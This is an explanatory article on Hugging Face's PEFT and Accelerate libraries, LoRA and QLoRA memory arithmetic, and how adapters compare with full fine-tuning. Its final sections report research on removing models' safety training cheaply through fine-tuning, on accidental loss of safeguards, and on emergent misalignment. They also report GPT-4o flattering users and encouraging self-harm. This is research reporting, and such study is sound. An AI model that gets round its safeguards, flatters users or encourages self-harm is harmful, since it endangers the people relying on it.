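# Hugging Face's PEFT and Accelerate libraries and the cheap fine-tuning of open-weight models

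## How fine-tuning a large model came to fit on one graphics card, 2021 to 2023

PEFT and Accelerate are free software libraries from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes tools for working with them. People use the two libraries to adapt large language models on modest hardware, sometimes on a single graphics card. A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on an enormous amount of text. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

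People usually change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text, or to write in the format an office needs. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which required a rack of expensive machines for the largest open-weight models. Between 2021 and 2023, three developments reduced the hardware needed: a way to train far fewer parameters (LoRA), software that spreads a model over the available hardware (Accelerate), and a way to store the parameters that aren't being trained in a quarter of the space (QLoRA). The arithmetic below uses a model with 65 billion parameters, the size of the largest LLaMA model Meta released in early 2023.

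### Why training takes more memory than running

To run a model at full speed, a computer holds its weights in the memory of a graphics card (GPU), a processor that does many multiplications at once. At the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 130 GB.

Training needs more than those weights. The program feeds in an example, measures how wrong the output is, and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and usually stores each at 32 bits.

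*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) put the memory needed to fully fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB. In slides for a conference later that year, Dettmers and colleagues counted 2 bytes per parameter for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages, or 780 GB for 65 billion parameters. The data-centre cards that Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) priced at about $15,000 each held 80 GB, so ten of them would hold the 780 GB with 2 GB to spare on each.

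The 780 GB is a minimum. Many training set-ups also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because repeated small updates get lost in 16-bit rounding. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) includes that copy in its total of 16 bytes per parameter, which would be 1,040 GB for the 65-billion-parameter model. Training also needs memory for the activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the program has to keep until it works back through the layers. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and whose weights occupy only 3 GB. Weights, gradients and optimizer together took 24 GB, and the activations for a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) took another 60 GB. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when the program needs them, cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but added roughly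 a third more computation.

By Hugging Face's count in 2022, the open-weight model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, needed eight 80 GB graphics cards to run and 72 to fine-tune.

### LoRA: training a small correction

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis about what fine-tuning does to these grids. Earlier work had found that large trained models could learn new tasks even when training could move them in only a few directions. Perhaps, then, the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. Low-rank adaptation builds that assumption into the training:

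W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The user picks the rank r, which sets how much the correction can express, and α, a constant that scales the correction. LoRA freezes W. The program still uses W in every calculation, but it computes no gradient and Adam keeps no averages for it. Training changes only the small matrices A and B, which together make up the adapter.

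Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses these same dimensions and gives the general count as the rank, r, times the sum of the matrix's two sides. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the number of entries in the matrix is the product of its sides.

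Before the first training step, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros. Their product is zero, so W′ equals W and the model starts out unchanged. If both matrices were random, their product would alter the model slightly before training began. If both were zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor.

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft tried the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and training ran about 25% faster. (The 1.2 TB is about 7 bytes per parameter, well under the 12 counted above, so the saving against a standard Adam set-up would be larger.) The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customized versions of the model would take up 354 GB, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Users can also add BA into W after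 training to get a single model that runs at the speed of the original. Earlier adapter designs did not allow this because they inserted extra layers, which slowed the output by 20 to 30% on a smaller model handling one short text at a time.

Hu and colleagues found that on two of their test tasks, setting r to one worked about as well as setting it to 64, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. They did not expect such a small r to work for every task. Their example was a task in a different language from the one the model had learned from, where retraining the whole model could well work better.

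If the adapters for the 65-billion-parameter model amount to 0.2% of its size, a share that Dettmers and colleagues describe as common, they contain 130 million trained parameters. At 12 bytes each, these take about 1.6 GB. The total memory needed falls from 780 GB to roughly 132 GB. The frozen 16-bit weights, which LoRA does not shrink, account for 130 GB of that. The job would fit on two 80 GB cards but not on one.

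### Accelerate: spreading the model over the hardware

Training on several cards presents a different difficulty, mostly a matter of routine changes to the code. Researchers usually write training code in PyTorch, a programming framework, as a short loop that fetches some examples, runs the model, computes the error, works backwards through the model, and updates its weights. A loop written for one card needs several changes to run on four, after which it no longer runs on one. Google's TPU chips require different changes.

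Hugging Face released Accelerate in 2021 to handle this bookkeeping while leaving the training loop under the user's control. *Introducing 🤗 Accelerate* shows an ordinary training loop with five added or altered lines. The first imports the library. The second creates an `Accelerator` object, which detects the available hardware, and the third takes the device setting from it. The fourth passes the model, the optimizer and the data through a function called `prepare()`, which wraps the model for use on several devices, moves everything to the right device and gives each device its own share of the examples. The fifth replaces PyTorch's usual `backward()` call with Accelerate's version, which adds the steps that 16-bit training requires. A command-line tool prompts the user for a few details about the machine, saves the answers and uses them to launch the script.

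At first this mainly meant data parallelism, in which every card holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. Training goes faster, but each card would still need the full 780 GB of memory.

Sharding is the remedy, and Accelerate offers it through Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which grew out of the ZeRO work, and PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). The launch post listed DeepSpeed support only as a plan, and FSDP support arrived with version 0.7. Rajbhandari and colleagues had described sharding in three stages. For the 65-billion-parameter model on 16 cards, at 12 bytes per parameter, dividing only Adam's averages among the cards leaves about 293 GB on each. Dividing the gradients as well reduces this to about 171 GB, and dividing the weights too reduces it to just under 49 GB, a sixteenth of the total. No card then holds the complete model. Hugging Face's *FSDP2*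 explains that each GPU gathers the parameters it lacks before a computation and frees them afterwards. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that the third stage increases traffic between cards by half.

Accelerate is also well known for running models that don't fit in GPU memory. With the setting `device_map="auto"`, the library first creates an empty version of the model, with the shape of every matrix but no numbers, to calculate how much memory each layer will need. It then fills the GPU, puts as many of the remaining layers as it can in the computer's ordinary memory, and stores the rest on disk. Hugging Face's *How 🤗 Accelerate runs very large models thanks to PyTorch* (2022) gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers on a machine with one Titan RTX card. At 32 bits per parameter, 10 layers fit on the card, 8 went to ordinary memory and 22 to disk. At 16 bits,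 22 fit on the card, 16 went to ordinary memory and 2 to disk. Accelerate copies each offloaded layer to the GPU when it is needed and removes it afterwards, which is slow, especially from disk.

Hugging Face's guide to the placement function, *Handling big models*, says that offloading supports only running a model, not training it, and that when a model spans several GPUs, only one of them works at a time. The function later became useful for training in combination with adapters, as Hugging Face's *Accelerate 1.0.0* recounts. That announcement came three and a half years after the library's launch, when Accelerate had passed 100 million downloads and nearly every other Hugging Face package relied on it. The developers declared the core of its programming interface stable with the final version 1.0 in October 2024.

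Sharding divides the 780 GB of memory among more cards, and offloading moves part of a model somewhere slower, but neither reduces the total or the number of parameters a training run updates. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on one card required a smaller total.

### bitsandbytes and QLoRA: storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

Because LoRA freezes the model's original weights, training no longer adjusts them in small steps, and they can be stored with less precision. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. The simplest version scales a set of numbers by the largest and rounds the results. If the largest is 5.4 and the 8-bit format runs from −127 to 127, the scaling factor is 127/5.4, or about 23.5. Multiplying a weight of 1.2 by this factor and rounding gives 28, and dividing 28 by 23.5 recovers 1.19. The computer stores 28 for that weight and a single scaling factor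 for the whole set.

Tim Dettmers's library bitsandbytes supplies this kind of storage. In August 2022 Hugging Face connected the library's 8-bit mode to Accelerate and to Transformers, the company's main library for loading and running models. The 8-bit mode processed unusually large values separately, at 16 bits, because they would otherwise make the rounding of the values around them much less accurate. BLOOM could then run on four 80 GB cards instead of eight, though 15 to 23% more slowly. The 65-billion model would still take up 65 GB, too much for a 48 GB card. Dettmers and colleagues also considered the quantization methods of the time suitable only for running models, because they failed during training.

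QLoRA, which Dettmers and three co-authors at the University of Washington published in May 2023, trains LoRA adapters on top of a base model stored in 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. The weights of a trained network mostly follow a bell curve around zero. The 4-bit NormalFloat format, NF4, therefore places its values according to the quantiles of a bell curve, so that each should represent about the same number of weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 0.08 to 0.09 apart near zero, where most weights lie, and about 0.3 apart at the ends. One of the 16 values is exactly zero. In a test across models of up to 13 billion parameters, NF4 gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 27.4, against 29.5 for the best ordinary 4-bit floating-point format and 34.3 for 4-bit integers.

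One extreme weight would still stretch the scale for all the others, so QLoRA limits its effect by splitting the weights into blocks of 64, each with its own scaling factor. At 32 bits per factor, this adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter, which is a lot for a four-bit parameter. Double quantization quantizes the factors too, to 8 bits each, in groups of 256 with one 32-bit factor per group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 0.127 bits per parameter, and saves about 3 GB over 65 billion parameters.

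So the example's weights take 4.127 bits each, or about 33.5 GB, where they took 130. A 48 GB card can hold them.

How does anyone train through numbers so coarse? Suppose a layer receives an input x and computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, and suppose g is the error signal that comes back to it from the layer above. Ordinary calculus gives the gradients:

- for B: (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- for A: (α/r) Bᵀgxᵀ
- to pass down to the layer below: Wᵀg + (α/r) AᵀBᵀg

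The frozen W appears only in the third line, where the program only reads it. Whenever a calculation uses W, bitsandbytes expands the 4-bit values to 16 bits, and the program multiplies by them and discards the expanded copy. Training changes only the adapters, which stay in 16 bits throughout. Training the 4-bit weights directly would fail because a typical update is far smaller than the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, so rounding would erase it.

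The last component, paged optimizers, is meant to prevent crashes when an unusually long text pushes memory use above what the card has. Paged optimizers use a feature of Nvidia's hardware to move Adam's averages into the computer's ordinary memory when the card fills up, and to bring them back when the optimizer needs them. Dettmers and colleagues offered few measurements of this. They called paged optimizers critical for fitting their two largest models on 24 and 48 GB cards, and found no loss of speed with the 65-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16. They left the question of when paging slows training to later work.

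QLoRA fits a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB card with only a few gigabytes left for activations. Dettmers and colleagues list the model at 41 GB. In their conference slides, they give QLoRA's total memory use, including adapters, gradients and optimizer, as 5.2 bits per parameter, which would be about 42 GB for a model of this size. The items on the slide add up to 5.6 bits, or 45.5 GB.

### Guanaco: a chatbot from one card in a day

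To demonstrate the method, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on 9,209 conversations from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection, and called the results Guanaco. Training took 24 hours on a single professional GPU for the 65-billion-parameter version and less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card for the 33-billion-parameter version. The larger model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free service in the spring of 2023, which is very weak by 2026 standards.

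The Vicuna benchmark consists of 80 questions. For each, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared ChatGPT's answer with Guanaco's and marked each out of ten. Guanaco's score is its marks as a percentage of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 tended to give a higher mark to whichever answer came first, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. Guanaco scored 101.9% in one order and 96.7% in the other, so the order determined which model came out ahead. The 99.3% figure is the average of the two, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 points either way.

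Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They thought the wide intervals came from the marking scale, since nobody had defined what an eight out of ten means, and recommended head-to-head contests with chess-style ratings instead. In those contests human judges also placed Guanaco 65B above ChatGPT, by 1,023 points to 916. But the same judges ranked the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco third of eight systems, ahead of the 33-billion one, while GPT-4 ranked the 7-billion model last. On individual questions GPT-4 agreed only weakly with the human majority, and it rated its own answers much more generously than people did. On a second, larger set of 953 questions, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than Guanaco. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which answers were better, and in their abstract they called the chatbot benchmarks of the day "not trustworthy".

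On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4% before it was fine-tuned into Guanaco and 62.2% after. Fine-tuning had taught the model to hold a conversation, but the scores suggest it had not taught it more chemistry or law. Guanaco would also still confidently state that 1,833 was prime, although it is 3 × 13 × 47.

The paper's abstract also says that QLoRA preserves the performance of full 16-bit fine-tuning, but the direct comparisons behind that claim only cover models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers could not afford full fine-tuning of the 33- and 65-billion-parameter models, and they wrote that they had not established parity at those sizes. Other groups later took up the question. The Guanaco experiment did show that one person with one card could turn a raw 65-billion-parameter model into a usable assistant in a day.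 Dettmers and colleagues welcomed this as a way to narrow the gap between large corporations and small teams, but they also called fine-tuning a dual-use technology that people could abuse.

On the day the QLoRA paper appeared, Hugging Face announced in *Making LLMs even more accessible with bitsandbytes, 4-bit quantization and QLoRA* that Transformers could load most of its models in 4 bits with one extra setting. Bitsandbytes handled the 4-bit storage, Accelerate placed the layers, and PEFT supplied the adapters. Hugging Face tested the combination on an Nvidia T4, a 16 GB card available for free through Google's Colab service. With gradient checkpointing on, it could train a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose 16-bit weights alone would not have fit on the card, on texts of 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, training ran out of memory unless double quantization was also on.

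## The PEFT library, its adoption, and how adapters compare with full fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

Hugging Face announced PEFT in February 2023, three months before QLoRA appeared. Researchers had already published several methods of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest. Each method tended to come with its own code, so trying a second one meant starting again. PEFT gave LoRA a shared interface with a few methods that train a "soft prompt", a sequence of numbers placed before the user's text. These numbers are unreadable to people but steer the model much as a written instruction would.

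### From base model to adapter

Suppose a cook has a few hundred recipes in a consistent house style and wants a model that writes new ones the same way. With PEFT and TRL, Hugging Face's library of training routines, the program is short:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from peft import LoraConfig, get_peft_model
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from trl import SFTConfig, SFTTrainer

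base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B", dtype="bfloat16")
settings = LoraConfig(
    task_type="CAUSAL_LM", target_modules=["q_proj", "v_proj"],
    r=8, lora_alpha=32)
model = get_peft_model(base, settings)

recipes = load_dataset("json", data_files="recipes.jsonl", split="train")
trainer = SFTTrainer(model=model, train_dataset=recipes,
    args=SFTConfig(output_dir="checkpoints"))
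trainer.train()
model.save_pretrained("recipe-adapter")
```

`LoraConfig` holds the rank, the scaling constant α and the names of the matrices to adapt. Here those are two matrices from the attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another. `get_peft_model` freezes the base model and adds a pair of small matrices beside each chosen one. Training then runs as usual. This model has about 3.2 billion parameters, and at rank 8 the program trains 2.3 million new ones, or 0.07% as many. The last line saves them in a file of about 9 MB, whereas a full copy of the model would take more than 6 GB.

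The saved folder contains the adapter's weights and a small configuration file with the name of the base model, which the adapter needs to run. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that Transformers reads this name, loads the base model and attaches the adapter.

After training, a user can merge the adapter into the base weights or keep the two separate. Keeping them separate lets the user hold several adapters in memory and switch between them with one command. PEFT can also overwrite one LoRA adapter with another in place, so a model compiled for speed doesn't have to be recompiled. Schulman (2025) points out in *LoRA Without Regret* that a single server can hold many adapters and apply different ones to different customers' requests in the same batch.

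### Seventy billion parameters on two gaming cards

Guanaco was trained on a 48 GB professional card, but in March 2024 the research company Answer.AI showed that a home computer with two 24 GB gaming cards could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. The weights take about 36 GB at QLoRA's 4.127 bits per parameter, too much for either card alone. Sharding them with PyTorch's FSDP puts about 18 GB on each card and keeps both working.

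FSDP could not shard bitsandbytes' 4-bit values because it only sharded floating-point formats, and bitsandbytes packed the values into integers. Answer.AI, working with Dettmers and engineers at Hugging Face, changed bitsandbytes so that it could label the same bits as floating-point numbers. FSDP could then pass them between GPUs without interpreting them. Transformers' training code now makes the matching adjustment automatically.

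Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* lists 24 GB of GPU memory as enough for QLoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, a current 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unsloth makes a faster training library on top of PEFT. The guide puts ordinary LoRA at "more than 36 GB". That figure must be a loose lower bound or assume some compression, because the 16-bit weights alone take up 54 GB. The guide puts full fine-tuning at about four times as much memory. People without a suitable card can use Kaggle, a Google service that offers 30 free hours on two 16 GB cards. Unsloth supports new models quickly. On 4 December 2026 it added LoRA training for the newer Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to Local Model Watch's *Unsloth v0.1.927-beta公開* (2026).

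A 24 GB card could already train the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco in 2023. The memory needed per parameter has therefore hardly changed since, but the models that fit on such a card have become far more capable.

### Why almost everyone uses LoRA

By June 2026 PEFT contained more than 40 methods, but its users had mostly settled on LoRA. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards, the description pages on its site, that named exactly one parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. LoRA was the method on 20,509 of them, or 98.4%. A sample of 10,000 files from an outside site for image models contained 7,111 LoRA adapters and 374 of the two other types that Hugging Face could identify, so LoRA made up 95% of the identified adapters. Among programs on GitHub that import a PEFT configuration, LoRA's share was lower, at 71.3%, perhaps because people who compare methods import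 many of them. Hugging Face calls all three estimates imperfect, but only large errors would change LoRA's first-place ranking.

LoRA may be the best choice for most people, but Hugging Face's developers suspect that it is also popular because it came early. It has the most tutorials and the best support in other software as a result, so newcomers pick it and write more tutorials. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, loads only LoRA adapters, so someone who trained with a better method would have had no easy way to deploy the result. PEFT can now convert some other adapters into LoRA form. In a test with an image adapter trained by a method called GraLoRA, the conversion lowered the score for resemblance to the target from 0.702 to 0.694, which the developers considered virtually identical.

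PEFT is still being extended. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* listed version 0.20.0 as the latest stable release in August 2026, so PEFT had not yet reached version 1.0, which Accelerate reached in 2024.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The front page of Hugging Face's *PEFT* documentation describes the results as "comparable to a fully fine-tuned model". The methods page qualifies this, saying that training fewer parameters limits what a method can express and that equal performance isn't guaranteed.

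The best-known evidence that LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning comes from the 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using both question-and-answer sets and billions of tokens of raw text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning, but it also did less damage to the model's existing abilities in other areas. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had ranks 10 to 100 times those of a typical adapter, so the low-rank correction that Hu and colleagues had hypothesized doesn't describe heavy retraining very well.

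In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab studied when the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears. They had a commercial interest in the answer, since the company launched a LoRA-based training service that same week. They trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each setup. They measured log loss rather than grading the models' answers. Log loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next token, and it is less noisy than an exam score.

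On small and medium-sized sets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and ended at the same loss. When the dataset exceeded what the adapter could hold, LoRA fell behind because training became less efficient, though the loss didn't hit a hard floor. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches.

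Two settings mattered a great deal:

- The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Schulman had no adequate theory of why. An experimenter who reuses the old rate will conclude that LoRA is worse than it is.
- LoRA needed to cover all the layers, above all the MLP blocks, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.

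This second result raises doubts about PEFT's default for common models, which is to adapt attention matrices such as the two in the recipe example. Adapting every linear layer in that example would raise the number of trained parameters from 2.3 million to 12.2 million, still under 0.4% of the model.

An adapter's size limits how much it can memorize. Schulman cites earlier work that put the limit for neural networks at about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical text carries about 1 bit per token for a model that hasn't seen it. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a rank-16 adapter on all layers has about 44 million parameters, so by this rule it could memorize about 88 million tokens, which is plenty for a few thousand conversations. Even a rank-256 adapter could memorize only about 1.4 billion tokens, so it is not surprising that LoRA struggled with the billions of tokens in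 Biderman and colleagues' experiments. The rule is rough, because the 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, and because learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorizing every example.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each score carries perhaps one bit of information, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long. Schulman's experiment on competition mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the same Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning to within the noise of such experiments.

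LoRA also saves about a third of the computation in each pass. Full fine-tuning multiplies by matrices of W's size three times: to run the layer, to pass the error down, and to calculate W's gradient. LoRA skips the gradient calculation for W and adds only the much smaller multiplications by A and B.

Others have reproduced some of these results. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with little training data, and found the same tenfold difference in learning rate. Baseten (2025), which hosts models for customers, trained adapters to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, at which point ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

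*Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that in reinforcement learning with moderate batch sizes, raising the adapter's rank past a threshold made the model fail suddenly and irrecoverably, which the paper calls rank collapse. Schulman's runs had shown no such failure. Both results support using a small adapter for reinforcement learning, but the claim that any rank will work looks too optimistic.

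All this still leaves a user guessing at the rank for a particular dataset. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) proposes to calculate it by measuring dataset and adapter in the same unit. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, that token costs one bit to encode; at one eighth, it costs three. The total over a dataset is

bits(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

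where p is the probability the base model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The same documents are therefore "smaller" for a model that already half knows their contents. To measure adapters, Engram, a company that trains models for individual users, generated artificial datasets with an exact number of bits and trained on them. In one run a rank-6 adapter absorbed 6.67 KB of a 6.75 KB dataset. Capacity rose with rank, but each added parameter stored less than the one before, so doubling the rank doesn't double what the adapter holds. That undermines any flat figure per parameter, including the 2 bits used above. Engram reports that its predictions also held on real datasets. They concern the rank needed to fit the training data, though, and a user who wants a house style rather than a memorized cookbook may get by with less.

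### Whether another method beats LoRA

Nearly every one of the 40-odd methods in PEFT has a paper reporting that it beats LoRA. Hugging Face's developers give these results little weight, because researchers need to beat the existing benchmark and even honest ones may spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals. *Beyond LoRA* cites a 2026 study in which LoRA caught up with supposedly better methods once its learning rate had been tuned as well. *PEFT-Bench*, by Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, also describes existing comparisons as narrow and difficult to reproduce.

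Hugging Face therefore ran its own comparison, using the same model, data, code and hardware for every method. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions to math problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Method | Correct answers | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |
| Plain LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| Rank-stabilized LoRA | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |

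Plain LoRA scores poorly, and Hugging Face advises against it. Rank-stabilized LoRA scores five points higher with practically the same memory. Lily scores another 1.7 points higher but uses 3 GB more. Whether the gain justifies the extra memory depends on the GPU, since Lily is the only one of the four methods that doesn't fit in 24 GB.

The developers acknowledge that the settings chosen for each method may favour some over others. A fair search over every setting of every method would take a great deal of computation, and they invite anyone who can find better settings to submit them. The five-point gap in the table between plain and rank-stabilized LoRA suggests how serious the problem is. The rank-stabilized version differs only in dividing α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank, which makes the correction 5.7 times as large at rank 32. Schulman shows that, with the Adam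 optimizer, adjusting the learning rates and starting values can cancel out a change in α almost exactly. The gap is therefore between two settings of what is basically one method, and it is three times Lily's lead over the better setting. A careful search might well close or widen that lead.

In an image-generation test, Hugging Face fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to draw a particular plush cat in new scenes. OFT, which rotates the existing weights instead of adding a correction to them, scored higher than LoRA on resemblance (0.708 against 0.697) and used less memory (9.01 GB against 9.97 GB). The memory saving looks reliable, but the 0.011 gap in resemblance is hardly more than the 0.008 that the developers dismissed when they converted the GraLoRA adapter.

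For someone fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples, the choice between LoRA and its alternatives probably matters less than the learning rate and which layers are adapted. Trying an alternative in PEFT only requires replacing `LoraConfig` with another configuration class, such as `OFTConfig`.

### Adapters for agents and for research

By late 2026 people were using adapters to improve AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. A model that works well in one harness may perform poorly in another. To address this, Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (November 2026) presented separate LoRA adapters for three harnesses, pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent, each trained by reinforcement learning inside its own harness.

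The base model was Qwen3.8-27B. With the pi harness, it solved 39% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and used an average of 2,900 tokens per task. With the adapter, it solved 55% and used 1,500, according to the passages of the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026). *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (林, 2026) reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, rose from 39.2% to 64.7%. Hugging Face also merged the three adapters into one that works in all three harnesses. These gains are large for a model whose own weights did not change, but they come from Hugging Face's own tests in the harnesses it trained the adapters for.

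Small adapters also make reinforcement learning easier to organize. Some machines generate attempts while another updates the model, so the latest weights constantly have to be copied to the machines generating attempts. For a 27-billion-parameter model, copying all the weights would mean sending 54 GB after an update. A rank-1 adapter is a few megabytes, so the machines can exchange it through ordinary shared storage, as *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes.

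Researchers outside the large laboratories have used adapters to study how models become misaligned. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing code with undisclosed security flaws, and some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. They used LoRA for the open-weight models in the study. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, and in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter.

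An adapter that small is convenient to study as well as cheap to train. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the adapted layer computes

W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

The product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only shift the layer's output along one fixed direction, b, by a varying amount. Researchers can record that number for every token to see when the adapter acts and how strongly. Full fine-tuning would have spread the same change over billions of weights.

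## Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning: the evidence from 2023 to 2026

Fine-tuning that teaches a model to write recipes in a house style can also change which requests it refuses. In October 2023, researchers reported undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model, on a single GPU for less than $200. Their result started a debate about whether safeguards, meaning a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, can last once its weights are public.

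### Why further training can undo a refusal

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict ordinary text. The developer adds safeguards later by training the model on examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal. This makes refusals likely without erasing what the model knows about the subject. The safeguards are changes to the same matrices that hold everything else the model has learned, so the developer can't lock them separately, and further training can change those matrices again.

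*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University policy brief, gives evidence for this account. After fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, models complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples hadn't covered. The models probably had the relevant knowledge already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it to them.

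Companies that keep a model on their own servers can also use separate programs to screen every prompt and answer, and they can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Developers can't enforce these protections on a model that people download and run themselves. Some publish a filter alongside their model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can easily disable the filter.

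Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which by Casper and colleagues' count was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

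### Losing safeguards by accident

OpenAI and other companies have also let customers upload examples to fine-tune private versions of some closed models on the companies' servers. Henderson and colleagues used OpenAI's service to undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, and found this as easy as with the open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Screening customers' examples for harmful content would not have been enough to stop them.

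They also fine-tuned both models on popular, harmless datasets. The models still complied with more harmful requests than before, though the increase was smaller. Someone could build a homework app for schoolchildren this way without realizing that the model had lost part of its safety training. The brief recommends warning customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

Researchers at the National Research Council Canada studied this accidental loss in a set-up that many PEFT users would recognize, with LoRA adapters on small models stored in 4 bits. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on two sets of about 14,600 general questions and answers, none of them about safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed,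 which controls the chance elements of training. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and had another model judge whether the answers helped. The harmfulness score is the share of requests a model helped with.

Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the exact score depended partly on chance. The widest spread was among Llama runs that differed only in their random seed, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Even a single model's score changed when the researchers repeated the test, because text generation is partly random. A developer who trains and tests each version once could easily conclude that one dataset is safer when the difference came from the seed.

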